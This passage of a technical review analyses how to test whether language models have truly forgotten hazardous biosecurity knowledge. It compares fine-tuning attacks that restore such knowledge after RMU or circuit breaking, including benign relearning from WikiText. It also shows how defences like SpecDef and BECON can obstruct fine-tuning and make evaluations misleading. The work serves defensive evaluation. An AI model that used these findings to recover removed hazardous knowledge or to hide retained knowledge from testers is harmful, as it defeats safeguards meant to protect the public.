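| Weak filter (reference) | 325 | 85 million | 1 | 0.92 |
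| Strict filter (reference) | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1 |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1 |

All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the researchers probably tested the models every 25 steps. If so, the RMU model reached the target between steps 25 and 50, and its ratio to the strict reference could be as low as 0.07. The other three models reached the target within one interval of each other, so they are practically tied.

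Biology made up about 137 million tokens, or 3.7%, of the 3.7-billion-token corpus. The strict reference had to train on the equivalent of two-thirds of all the biology in the corpus before it caught up with the unfiltered model, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. The RMU model probably would not have caught up so quickly if it had lost its knowledge of biology.

### 305 million tokens of biosecurity papers

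O'Brien and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-weight models on the WMDP forget set, going through all 24,453 papers twice. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and the run lasted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The learning rate was 0.00002.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times. Two runs updated all the weights, and two used LoRA, which needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. They also tried mixing WikiText into the biosecurity papers, but left it out because it didn't make the attack stronger.

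The filtered models were compared with two versions of circuit breaking, which had resisted tampering best in earlier benchmarking. One was the standard method. The other added latent adversarial training, in which an automated adversary changes the model's activations during the defence training to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The aim is to teach the model to suppress the behaviour despite these changes. The adversary worked on six layers and had four attempts to improve its changes at each training step.

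O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. It took a lot of compute to run, and other researchers had found that it struggled to withstand fine-tuning and damaged the model's general abilities.

Before the fine-tuning attack, circuit breaking looked like a better defence than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions, but the attack reversed the order. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues put the models' advantage over circuit breaking at more than tenfold. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did about as well overall as standard circuit breaking.

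They plot accuracy during the attack but don't calculate tokens to baseline. An advantage of more than ten times corresponds to a relearning ratio below 0.1. The exact ratio is unknown because the references had not reached the baseline when the run ended, which gives only a minimum for their tokens to baseline.

Step counts from different studies aren't comparable because the steps differ in size. O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens per step, while Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 biology tokens per step. The 50 steps that undid RMU on Wikipedia therefore contained as many biology tokens as about 430 steps of O'Brien and colleagues' attack on the larger models.

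The forget set includes papers that the benchmark's developers used to write the questions, so fine-tuning on it directly taught some of the answers. This should have made relearning easier for the filtered reference models. They still resisted the attack, which makes the result stronger.

Other choices in the experiment may have made the attack look weaker than it could be. O'Brien and colleagues report the mean of the four runs, but an attacker would keep the best one. They also used a single learning rate for the main results. In their separate experiments with false papers, gradually raising the learning rate at the start made training more stable and the attacks slightly more effective. They describe their attacks as a lower bound on what a determined adversary could achieve and say different attacks would probably extract more.

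Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models clearly helped against attacks through prompts and activations, but it may have made only a slight difference to fine-tuning. Most of the resistance to fine-tuning therefore came from the missing data.

### Relearning from text without biology

Benign relearning is the recovery of target knowledge after training on text that doesn't contain it. O'Brien and colleagues tested for it by repeating the fine-tuning with the same settings on WikiText alone. Both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity questions stayed the same.

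This comparison is the easiest in the study to interpret because the fine-tuning data contained almost nothing about biosecurity. When the data contain the target knowledge, both models learn from them, and the tester has to judge whether one learned suspiciously fast. WikiText may mention a virus occasionally, but the filtered models' scores didn't change, so it taught them nothing the test could detect. The circuit-broken models' gains must therefore have come from knowledge already in their weights.

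The same test can't give a relearning ratio, because the reference makes no progress towards the target performance. The test can reveal hidden knowledge but can't rule it out, since a defended model might recover the knowledge only after fine-tuning on biology. Shilov and colleagues used a mixture of half biology data and half other articles, so some of the RMU model's recovery could also have come from the other articles.

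### What the finish line measures

Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, use loss on held-out text to decide when a model has relearned the knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues use accuracy on exam questions. The choice of measure can change the ratio a great deal.

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens in a research paper don't convey a fact. A model can lower its loss by learning that papers have a methods section, how authors cite each other, and which technical words tend to occur together.

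In *DETER*, a document-filtered model with about a billion weights matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers after training on 100,000 tokens of PubMed text. Papers in the WMDP forget set average about 6,000 tokens, so 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers of that length. That is too little text to teach a model much medicine, so either the unfiltered model had only a small lead on this kind of text, or most of its lead came from style and vocabulary.

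Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, give some evidence about what fine-tuning recovers. They looked for the directions in which the activations of an 8-billion-weight Llama model vary most when it processes biosecurity text. The strongest directions were related to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and common words such as "the", while the weaker ones were related to specialised content, such as a particular strain of virus.

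The 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on ordinary text, so they are far from specific to biosecurity. When Sondej and colleagues simulated an attack of 50 fine-tuning steps, about a third of the weight change they analysed was in those same directions. Early relearning therefore seems to restore a lot of general vocabulary along with any facts.

This affects the relearning ratio in a predictable way. Suppose that a model needs K tokens to regain the facts and S tokens to pick up the style of the test text, and that the defended model and the reference both lack the style. Then

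relearning ratio = (K_defended + S) / (K_reference + S).

If K is 5 million for the defended model and 50 million for the reference, the ratio is 0.1 with no style to learn and 25/70, or 0.36, if S is 20 million. Learning the style takes both models the same time, which pushes the ratio towards 1 and makes the defence look better than it is. The formula is a simplification, since models learn facts and style at the same time.

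The problem is smaller in the Wikipedia experiment. The references had already trained on billions of tokens of Wikipedia articles about other subjects, so they had learned how such articles are written. They probably lacked mainly biology, including its vocabulary. This may be why they needed 85 to 92 million tokens, hundreds of times more than the document-filtered model in *DETER*.

Accuracy on questions measures factual knowledge more directly, but it is coarse. A model that was nearly certain of a wrong answer and now rates the right one almost as likely still gets no credit, so it can regain a lot of knowledge before its score changes. The score is also noisy. With 868 questions and an accuracy around 35%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is large compared with the narrow gap between the unfiltered model and its best references. The time at which a model reaches the target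 accuracy is therefore uncertain.

This finish line doesn't work for small models. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights scored too low on multiple-choice exams to show whether filtering had any effect. Accuracy can also rise through the test-taking shortcuts described earlier.

A third option is to measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer to a question. The style of research papers doesn't affect this measure, except where the answer itself is in that style, and the measure changes smoothly even when the model's choice of answer doesn't. *DETER* uses a version called task loss, which is the loss on the text of the correct answer given the question.

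Sondej and colleagues measured the average probability per token of the correct answer. For biosecurity, they fine-tuned each defended model for ten passes through 282 short texts and tested it on 95 questions kept out of those texts. They recorded the highest answer probability reached during the ten passes, reasoning that an attacker would stop at the best moment.

Their own defence changes the weights while avoiding the strongest shared directions. Across three models and five forget sets, its reduction in answer probability after the attack was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best rival method. On text about animal abuse, the rival methods had reduced the probability just as much before the attack, but fine-tuning completely reversed the reduction.

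These results rank the defences against each other, but the experiments included no never-trained reference model. A reference would show whether the remaining recovery is what any model would gain from the 282 texts, or whether some hidden knowledge remains in the model.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree that models treated after pretraining relearn faster than references, but not on how much faster.

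| Study | Defence | Reference | Finish line | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion weights | RMU | Document filtering | Loss on PubMed | 0.67 |
| Same | RMU | Token filtering, loss masking | Loss on PubMed | 0.33 |
| Same | RMU | Token filtering, removal | Loss on PubMed | 0.08 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | RMU | Weak and strict topic filters | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 0.14–0.15 |
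| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Circuit breaking | Keyword and classifier filters | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Below 0.1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference. Rathi and Radford's three ratios all use the same RMU model, attack and target. The document-filtered reference needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the reference trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. One reference needed almost nine times as many tokens as the other, although both are meant to represent a model that never learned medicine.

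Leakage could explain why the document-filtered model relearned quickly, since the filter kept some documents that contain medical passages. Over-filtering could explain part of the token-removal model's slow relearning, since medical words were removed even from ordinary text. If these are the main errors, the two references bracket the ideal one, and the true ratio for RMU lies between 0.08 and 0.67. This whole range is below 1, so RMU fails the relearning criterion whichever reference is better.

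The gap between references is sometimes smaller. It was 8% in the Wikipedia experiment, and in *DETER*, at roughly a billion weights, token removal required about twice as many tokens as document filtering.

The relearning target also affects the ratios, because Rathi and Radford pretrained on educational web pages but used PubMed papers for both the attack and the test. All of their models, including the unfiltered one, had to adapt to a new kind of text. This style effect should raise all three of their ratios by different amounts, and most for the document-filtered reference, which had the least medicine to relearn.

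RMU also damages the model in ways that fine-tuning has to repair. Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, but the loss dropped steeply almost immediately. If relearning takes only a few hundred thousand tokens, even a quick repair uses a noticeable share of them. The same repair would be a tiny share in the Wikipedia experiment, where the references needed over 85 million tokens.

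Model size also matters, because Rathi and Radford found that RMU lost its resistance faster than filtering did as their models grew. Size can't be the only explanation, because the smallest models in the table have a lower ratio than the 1.8-billion-weight models do against the document-filtered reference. The defences also differ. Circuit breaking and RMU both change activations, but nobody in these studies attacked both methods on the same models with the same data.

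*DETER* also reports a figure of about 1.5, but with the opposite meaning. RMU took roughly 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already pretrained on filtered data. That model had little medical knowledge to hide, so the result doesn't show whether RMU removes knowledge from a model that has it.

Because of these differences, a ratio quoted on its own is misleading. The same defended model can have a ratio of 0.67 against a leaky reference and 0.08 against a strictly filtered one. The token counts, the filter and the performance level that counts as relearned need to be reported with the ratio.

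### Is 300 million tokens a serious attack?

O'Brien and colleagues' attack processed 160,000 examples, more than any of the ten earlier attacks they compared it with. The largest of those processed 64,000, counting repeats, and the longest ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step. O'Brien and colleagues note that another group reported extensive fine-tuning at about the same time but gave no figures.

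They concede that 305 million tokens is still not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more. Doubling the 17-hour run on two GPUs would take another 34 GPU-hours. A filtered model that resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could fail after 50,000.

They reply that good data may be harder to get than computing time. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, although it contains only fairly harmless proxies for hazardous knowledge. They expect that a high-quality fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert input, and that truly hazardous material would be even harder to assemble. As a precaution, they also did not release the text that their filters removed.

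The reply has some merit, but $200,000 is a poor measure of what this attack would cost. The figure includes the exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The fine-tuning texts were published papers from PubMed, and a capable attacker could collect similar ones with a keyword search like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to filter their corpus. Papers on the most dangerous topics may be scarce or unpublished, so the reply is stronger there. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort spent on a dataset and the strength of the resulting attack is not well understood, and they leave it to future work.

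The cost of data also protects only models that lack the knowledge. WikiText is free to download and was enough to undo circuit breaking.

The test needs a training run long enough for the reference to reach the target performance, and 305 million tokens was not enough for a reference with 6.9 billion weights. Training longer on the same papers would mean a third and fourth pass through them. The reference might eventually start to memorise the papers, and its loss on other text or its score on questions from other papers could stop improving. Additional hazardous text would avoid this, but the tester would have to find it.

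## When the defended model relearns more slowly than the reference

Models defended with RMU or circuit breaking relearn faster than a never-trained reference. Models with other defences relearn more slowly, even though the reference starts with no knowledge of the subject. This can happen because the reference is an ordinary language model with a gap in its training data, so fine-tuning works on it normally. A developer can alter a model's weights so that fine-tuning works badly, without removing any information from them.

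### Gradient ascent during pretraining

*DETER* gives the clearest example in language models. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models on educational web pages, with medicine as the target knowledge. To build the reference, they ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up a fifth of all tokens. They then pretrained a model on the rest. On labelled test pages, the filter flagged 99% of the medical pages, but fewer than half of the pages it flagged were medical.

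Glarou and Jaggi trained the defended model on the same filtered corpus, but every 50 steps they ran one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed pages, at five times the ordinary learning rate (three times for the largest model). The ordinary steps that follow repair most of the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

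The table gives each model's tokens to baseline on PubMed papers, in millions, averaged over three runs.

| Weights | Document filtering (reference) | Token filtering | RMU on the filtered model | DETER | DETER ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
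| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

A lack of medical knowledge can't explain a ratio of 20, because the reference lacks it too. Some medical text got past the document filter, and gradient ascent may have cancelled what the DETER model learned from it. But token filtering catches more of that text, and at the largest size the token-filtered model needed only twice as many tokens as the reference. The DETER model needed nine times as many as the token-filtered model, so most of its resistance must come from something that makes medicine hard to learn.

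When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent during pretraining, it increased the training an attacker needed to recover the knowledge more than thirteenfold. Applying it to the finished 521-million-weight model, with the same pages and a penalty for drifting on other text, increased the training needed by only about 5%. They tried six other objectives for the suppression steps, and none gave a better trade-off between resistance and general performance.

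The side effects were modest. The largest DETER model's loss on ordinary web text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on the answers to biology exam questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone.

A high loss before the attack is a poor predictor of slow relearning. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps a running record of past gradients. When the ordinary steps and the suppression steps shared one record, a 113-million-weight model ended pretraining with a PubMed loss 10.99 above the unfiltered model's. With separate records, the gap was 0.47. Yet the two models needed almost the same number of tokens to relearn, 1.62 and 1.66 times the reference's count. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

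### A finish line two steps away

The attacker in *DETER* uses 40,960 tokens per step, so the largest reference reached the unfiltered model's loss in two or three steps. The DETER model took about 51 steps. The ratio would be about 25 if the reference needed exactly two steps and 17 if it needed three. The order of magnitude is reliable, but the paper's figure of 20.36 is more precise than the measurement allows.

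Before fine-tuning, the reference's PubMed loss was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it had very little catching up to do. The DETER model's was 8.04 above. Glarou and Jaggi also recorded each model's task loss, the loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions, at the moment it caught up on PubMed. This shows what the reference gained while catching up. The table gives the results for 521 million weights, relative to the unfiltered model.

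| Model | Task loss before the attack | Task loss on reaching the PubMed target |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (reference) | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| RMU on the filtered model | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The reference was no better at medical questions when it reached the target than when it started. It had adapted to the way PubMed papers are written but was still far behind the unfiltered model on medicine. The 100,000 tokens it needed are therefore a poor measure of how long a never-trained model takes to learn the subject, and the ratio of 20 mostly compares how quickly the two models adapt to a kind of text.

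Undoing DETER also took few tokens in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens required amount to about 350 papers of the length found in the WMDP forget set, and to 0.01% of the model's pretraining. Shilov and colleagues' references, trained on Wikipedia without biology, needed more than 40 times as many tokens to catch up. The subjects and models differ, but a ratio of 1 in that experiment corresponds to many more tokens than a ratio of 20 does here. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that their method makes relearning take more training, and acknowledge that every model reached the target within the attack budget.

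### Defences that obstruct fine-tuning

Another group of defences interferes with the attacker's optimiser. Suppose the loss is ½Lw², where w is a single weight and L is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηL)w. If η is greater than 2/L, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves w further from it. With a curvature of 10,000, the attacker must keep the learning rate below 0.0002. If the defender raises the curvature far enough, any learning rate below 2/L is too small to change the model usefully.

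Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, raise the curvature without changing what the model computes. For example, a developer can replace a weight of 2 with two consecutive weights, 0.0002 and 10,000. Their product is still 2, so every output stays the same, but changing the first weight by only 0.0001 now changes the product by 1.

Their method, SpecDef, does this to whole matrices. It picks a few layers, multiplies the strongest directions in each weight matrix by a large factor, and inserts an extra layer that divides by the same factor. Even with a factor of one billion, WMDP scores changed by at most 0.1 points, and scores on the other benchmarks changed by at most one point.

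Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on an 8-billion-weight Llama model already treated with ELM, an unlearning method. With ELM alone, the model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 20% to over 60% in 20 steps of fine-tuning at the highest learning rate tried. When they added SpecDef with a factor of 10,000, the model broke down within about ten steps at every learning rate, and its score never rose.

SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it can't have removed whatever ELM had only hidden. A tester who measured tokens to baseline would still record that the model never relearned, which is a better result than any never-trained reference could achieve.

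SpecDef isn't secure against a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such defences, someone who understands the method can restore fast fine-tuning with a linear increase in the model's size. They see it as useful for preventing accidental misuse.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that high curvature alone isn't enough to slow relearning, because the loss can still fall quickly where its slope is steep. Their method, BECON, also trains the model until the loss on harmful data is nearly flat around the released weights, so that each fine-tuning step lowers it only slightly.

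### Sweeping the learning rate

How strong an obstruction defence looks often depends on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model after each of several treatments and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. RepNoise disrupts the activations on harmful text, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The last row shows a model that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained with their strong filter.

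| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not in 510 steps | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not in 510 steps | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not in 510 steps | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strong filter | no result | no result | not in 510 steps | 126 |

TAR appears very resistant to relearning at the lowest learning rate, where its score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At the highest rate it lasted 66 steps, while the other treated Llama models lasted between 20 and 33. Even the untreated Llama, which has the knowledge, needed 93 steps at the lowest rate, so part of TAR's apparent resistance there is just slow training.

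The filtered model took the longest to relearn, but it relearned much faster than in O'Brien and colleagues' own attack, where it resisted 10,000 steps at a similar learning rate. Its starting score of 41% is close to its score on the original WMDP-Bio questions, some of which can be answered with test-taking shortcuts, so some of the gain may come from better guessing. Differences in the fine-tuning data could explain more of the gain. The filtered model is also an imperfect reference for the other rows, because it isn't a Llama model and its unfiltered counterpart scored only 53% on the original questions, below the 60% target.

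Nguyen and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with harmful requests and compliant answers. They measured the share of its responses that a moderation model flagged as harmful. This measure reflects the model's willingness to comply more than its knowledge.

| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 43% | 13% | 1% |
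| 0.00005 | 56% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.0001 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 55% | 56% | 55% |

All three end at about the same place, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. RepNoise resisted fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00005 but failed at 0.0001, so a sweep with widely spaced learning rates could easily miss the point where a defence fails.

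They also added BECON's terms to an unlearning method, NPO, which trains a model to disfavour the text in the forget set. After three passes of relearning, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone and stayed at 26% with BECON added. With 60 relearning examples, the scores were 63% and 36% respectively. BECON's terms are designed to make the loss hard to reduce, so the slower recovery is not evidence that they removed more biology. The experiment had no never-trained reference, and a tester who added one might well find that it relearned faster than the BECON model.

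### Slow relearning in image models

The same problem arises with the image generators in *UNO*, which Mandal and Gottwald had made forget either the digit 1 or male faces. The generators relearned the digit more slowly than their reference did, but relearned the faces faster. The table shows how much the share of 1s or male faces in each generator's output rose after relearning, divided by the rise in the reference. A value of 1 means equal recovery.

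| Treatment | Handwritten digits | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | not tested |
| Gradient ascent, alternating with training on retained images | 0.32 | not tested |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S (UNO plus surgery steps) | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Method of Moon and colleagues | 0.26 | 1.44 |

The digit generator with a score of zero is the easiest to explain. Gradient ascent had badly damaged it, raising its image error on a standard measure from 20.7 to 612. Its perfect resistance comes from this damage, since a model that can no longer draw digits won't draw the digit 1 after 50 more steps either.

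The generators treated with surgery, UNO and UNO-S still drew clean digits, with error scores between 21.8 and 23.0, so gross damage doesn't explain their slow recovery. Mandal and Gottwald read that slowness as a sign that the data had really gone. But a generator that had lost only the digit 1 should recover about as well as the reference, with a value near 1. A value of 0.27 means the two differ in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify. The figures are also rough, because each measurement used only 128 generated images.

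They also tested whether an attacker could recognise the training images from the model's loss. This test can't settle the question, because the attacker did no better than chance on the forgotten digit even before any unlearning.

A measure of success based on delay has the same weakness. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* adds up a model's excess loss on the forgotten data over the course of relearning, and treats a larger total as better forgetting. Under simplifying assumptions about the loss, its analysis gives

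delay ≤ (largest curvature ÷ smallest curvature) × (current loss − lowest possible loss).

The first factor describes how hard the loss is to minimise, and a developer can raise it without removing any knowledge. The proposed method mixes random noise into the weights partly to raise this factor. The second factor depends on how badly the model currently does on the forgotten data.

The paper's own results show that a long delay can be misleading. SalUn, a rival method, had a long delay on image classification, but its accuracy on the retained images was 57%, compared with 93% for a retrained model. In an image-generation test, the attacker switched from plain gradient descent to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight. The noise and gradient ascent then shortened the delay, from 530 to 507 when added to SalUn.

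### Why fast and slow relearning carry different weight

Let T* be the tokens that a perfectly filtered reference needs, as before. A defended model may save H tokens because it has hidden knowledge, and may need O extra tokens because something obstructs its fine-tuning. Then

relearning ratio = (T* − H + O) / T*.

A ratio below 1 means that H is greater than O. If the defence doesn't speed up fine-tuning, O is at least zero, so H must be positive and the model has kept something useful. A ratio of 1 or more means only that O is at least as large as H, which can be true of a model with no hidden knowledge and no obstruction, or of one with a great deal of both.

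For example, suppose T* is 100 million tokens. A model with a head start of 90 million tokens and an obstruction that adds 400 million needs 410 million to relearn, so it passes with a ratio of 4.1 despite its hidden knowledge.

Fast relearning doesn't always mean that the defended model kept the knowledge, either. Over-filtering can slow the reference, and a defence can occasionally speed up fine-tuning in general, which makes O negative. Rosati and colleagues saw this speed-up with SpecDef at a factor of 1,000, which is too small to make fine-tuning break down. When the attacker used Muon, a recent optimiser, the ELM-treated model reached the target in an average of 140 steps with SpecDef and 316 without it. The runs varied widely, but SpecDef seems to have halved the relearning time without adding any knowledge. A ratio of 0.5 is therefore suggestive evidence of retained knowledge, but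 a ratio of 0.14, like that of RMU on Wikipedia, would be much harder to explain by a general speed-up.

### Separating absence from obstruction

The most direct check is to apply the same defence to the reference. If the defence obstructs both models equally, the comparison becomes

(T* − H + O) / (T* + O),

which is below 1 whenever H is positive. *DETER* contains half of this experiment, since its RMU acted on an already filtered model and raised the attacker's cost by 47% at the largest size. If RMU caused a similar delay in Rathi and Radford's experiment, their ratio of 0.67 against the document-filtered reference would fall to about 0.45, a stronger sign of hidden knowledge. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different models.

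The correction fails when the obstruction is very large. With a head start of 90 million tokens and an obstruction of 10 billion, the corrected ratio is 0.99. A defence may also act differently on a model that never learned the subject, so the two values of O may not match.

A tester can also fine-tune the defended model and the reference on a harmless subject that neither has lost. If the defended model is slow to learn that subject too, the obstruction is general. SpecDef should slow both subjects alike, because it changes the curvature for every kind of data. BECON's obstruction targets harmful data, so a model treated with it would learn the harmless subject normally. Nguyen and colleagues found that their treated Llama 2 model learned to classify film reviews and news articles about as well as an untreated one or better, and scored about two points lower on school mathematics. Normal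 learning on a harmless subject therefore doesn't rule out obstruction on the removed one. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned only on PubMed, so nobody knows how their models learn other subjects.

If a defended model has hidden knowledge behind an obstruction, it might overtake the reference in a longer attack, once fine-tuning has weakened the obstruction. Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens, and the DETER model didn't overtake the reference. Its loss on medical questions stayed above the document-filtered reference's and ended level with the token-filtered model's. This is consistent with the model having little hidden medical knowledge and being slow to learn medicine.

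The remaining checks don't rely on relearning speed. A tester can measure recovery on held-out facts, which the fine-tuning data never mention, or use a linear probe to look for the information in the model's activations without any fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi leave an analysis of their models' internal representations to future work, including whether the slow learners contain different amounts of medical knowledge or only organise it differently.

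## Relearning some facts and recovering others

Fine-tuning a model on forgotten material also teaches it that material, so relearning speed always reflects both old knowledge and new. Deeb and Roger separate the two by fine-tuning the defended model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. The fine-tuning data don't contain the answers to the held-out facts, so any that the model recovers must have been in the weights already.

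### Splitting the facts

The developer unlearns a whole set of facts. The tester then divides the set into five equal parts, fine-tunes the defended model on four of them and asks it about the fifth.

This works only if the facts are independent, meaning that a model can't infer one from the others or from the rest of the training data. Two of Deeb and Roger's examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and learning the first doesn't help a model answer a question about the second. If the model does well on many such held-out questions, its weights still carry information about the answers, and the defence fails the information criterion too.

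Training on one fact can bring back another because the developer unlearned both in the same way. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to get questions about these facts wrong, training on four fifths of the facts should weaken that tendency for the remaining fifth too. Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if a defence hides each fact separately, for example in different layers.

Independence also allows a longer attack, because more training on the first four parts shouldn't teach the model the fifth. Other relearning tests lack this protection. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models once on the entire forget set and then tested them on the same set. Models unlearned with two of the methods regained an accuracy of about 77%, close to the original 78.9%, but some of that gain may be new learning from the attack rather than recovered knowledge.

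### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and four collections of multiple-choice questions. They split each collection into five parts of 157 questions. The model relearned the facts in four parts, 628 in total, then took a test on the fifth.

| Dataset | Content | How the parts stay independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Little overlap between events |
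| MMLU | Exam questions in ten broad categories | Whole categories go on one side of the split |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Removal of near-duplicates and skill questions |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Random by construction |

Deeb and Roger discarded any question in the original WMDP that was too similar to another, which left 785 of 3,260. Two of the original questions, for example, are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so relearning one would teach the answer to the other. Most of the discarded questions had been flagged wrongly, but the remaining set had less overlap.

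The model learned the facts in the first three datasets during pretraining. It couldn't have learned the birthdays that way, so Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on them before unlearning.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For the last method, they wrote a sentence for each wrong choice, such as one dating the king's accession to 1978, and fine-tuned the model on these sentences. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained knowledge fell by at most 5%.

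Deeb and Roger used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing. This checks whether unlearning affected the facts themselves and not just one way of writing them. For the attack, they tried six learning rates with up to six passes through the relearning questions, and kept the best result. They repeated this with a different part held out and averaged the scores.

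### Recovery rate

Their measure is

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the defended model after relearning ÷ held-out accuracy of the unfiltered model after the same relearning.

A rate of 100% means that unlearning made no lasting difference to the held-out facts.

For Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The need to protect other knowledge doesn't seem to explain these failures. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained knowledge fell to 25%, the model still recovered the dates of historical events after relearning. Gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge often failed too.

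RMU still had a high recovery rate on the birthdays, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are stored in superficial changes to the weights, which unlearning can reverse easily. Invented facts make a reference model easy to build, but this result suggests that they can make an unlearning method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

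The birthday result also depends on how unlearning was done. When gradient difference could change only the second half of the layers, as in the stress test described at the start, most of the accuracy came back. When it could change the whole model, most of the accuracy did not come back.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the attack did recover the birthdays, but its dataset accidentally included a few names repeated with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack no longer recovered most of the birthdays for those two methods. They don't explain why a few repeated names mattered so much. A tester should therefore check the fact set for such flaws before drawing conclusions.

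### What an ignorant model scores

A model without the knowledge will still answer about a quarter of four-choice questions correctly by chance, so a recovery rate of 35% does not mean that a third of the knowledge survived.

A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same attack. Its recovery rate would be 31.2% if the model that had learned them scored 100% after relearning, and higher if that model scored lower. The rates below 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers are therefore about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get, so both methods may have removed nearly all of that knowledge.

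The ignorant model's small margin over 25% may be luck, since 31.2% is the best score from many tries. Deeb and Roger estimate that a single score, based on two runs of 157 questions, could be off by up to 5.5 points in either direction.

A never-trained reference gives the missing baseline. The excess recovery is

excess recovery = held-out accuracy of the defended model after relearning − held-out accuracy of the reference after the same relearning.

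The numbers below are invented. They show two defended models beside the unfiltered model and the reference, all after the same relearning.

| Model (invented) | Held-out accuracy | Recovery rate | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68% | 100% | 37 points |
| Defended A | 62% | 91% | 31 points |
| Defended B | 35% | 51% | 4 points |
| Reference | 31% | 46% | 0 points |

A kept 31 of the 37 points that separate the unfiltered model from the reference, or 84% of the advantage that comes from having learned the material, so most of its knowledge was hidden rather than removed. B scored only 4 points higher than a model that never had the knowledge, so its 51% recovery rate is not good evidence that half of the knowledge survived. If each score is uncertain by 5.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 8, so B's true advantage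 could easily be zero.

Subtracting the reference's score also makes the test less sensitive to overlap between the relearning facts and the held-out ones, because the reference benefits from any overlap too. However, the measured excess recovery will be too large if the reference's training data was over-filtered, and too small if some of the removed facts leaked into that data.

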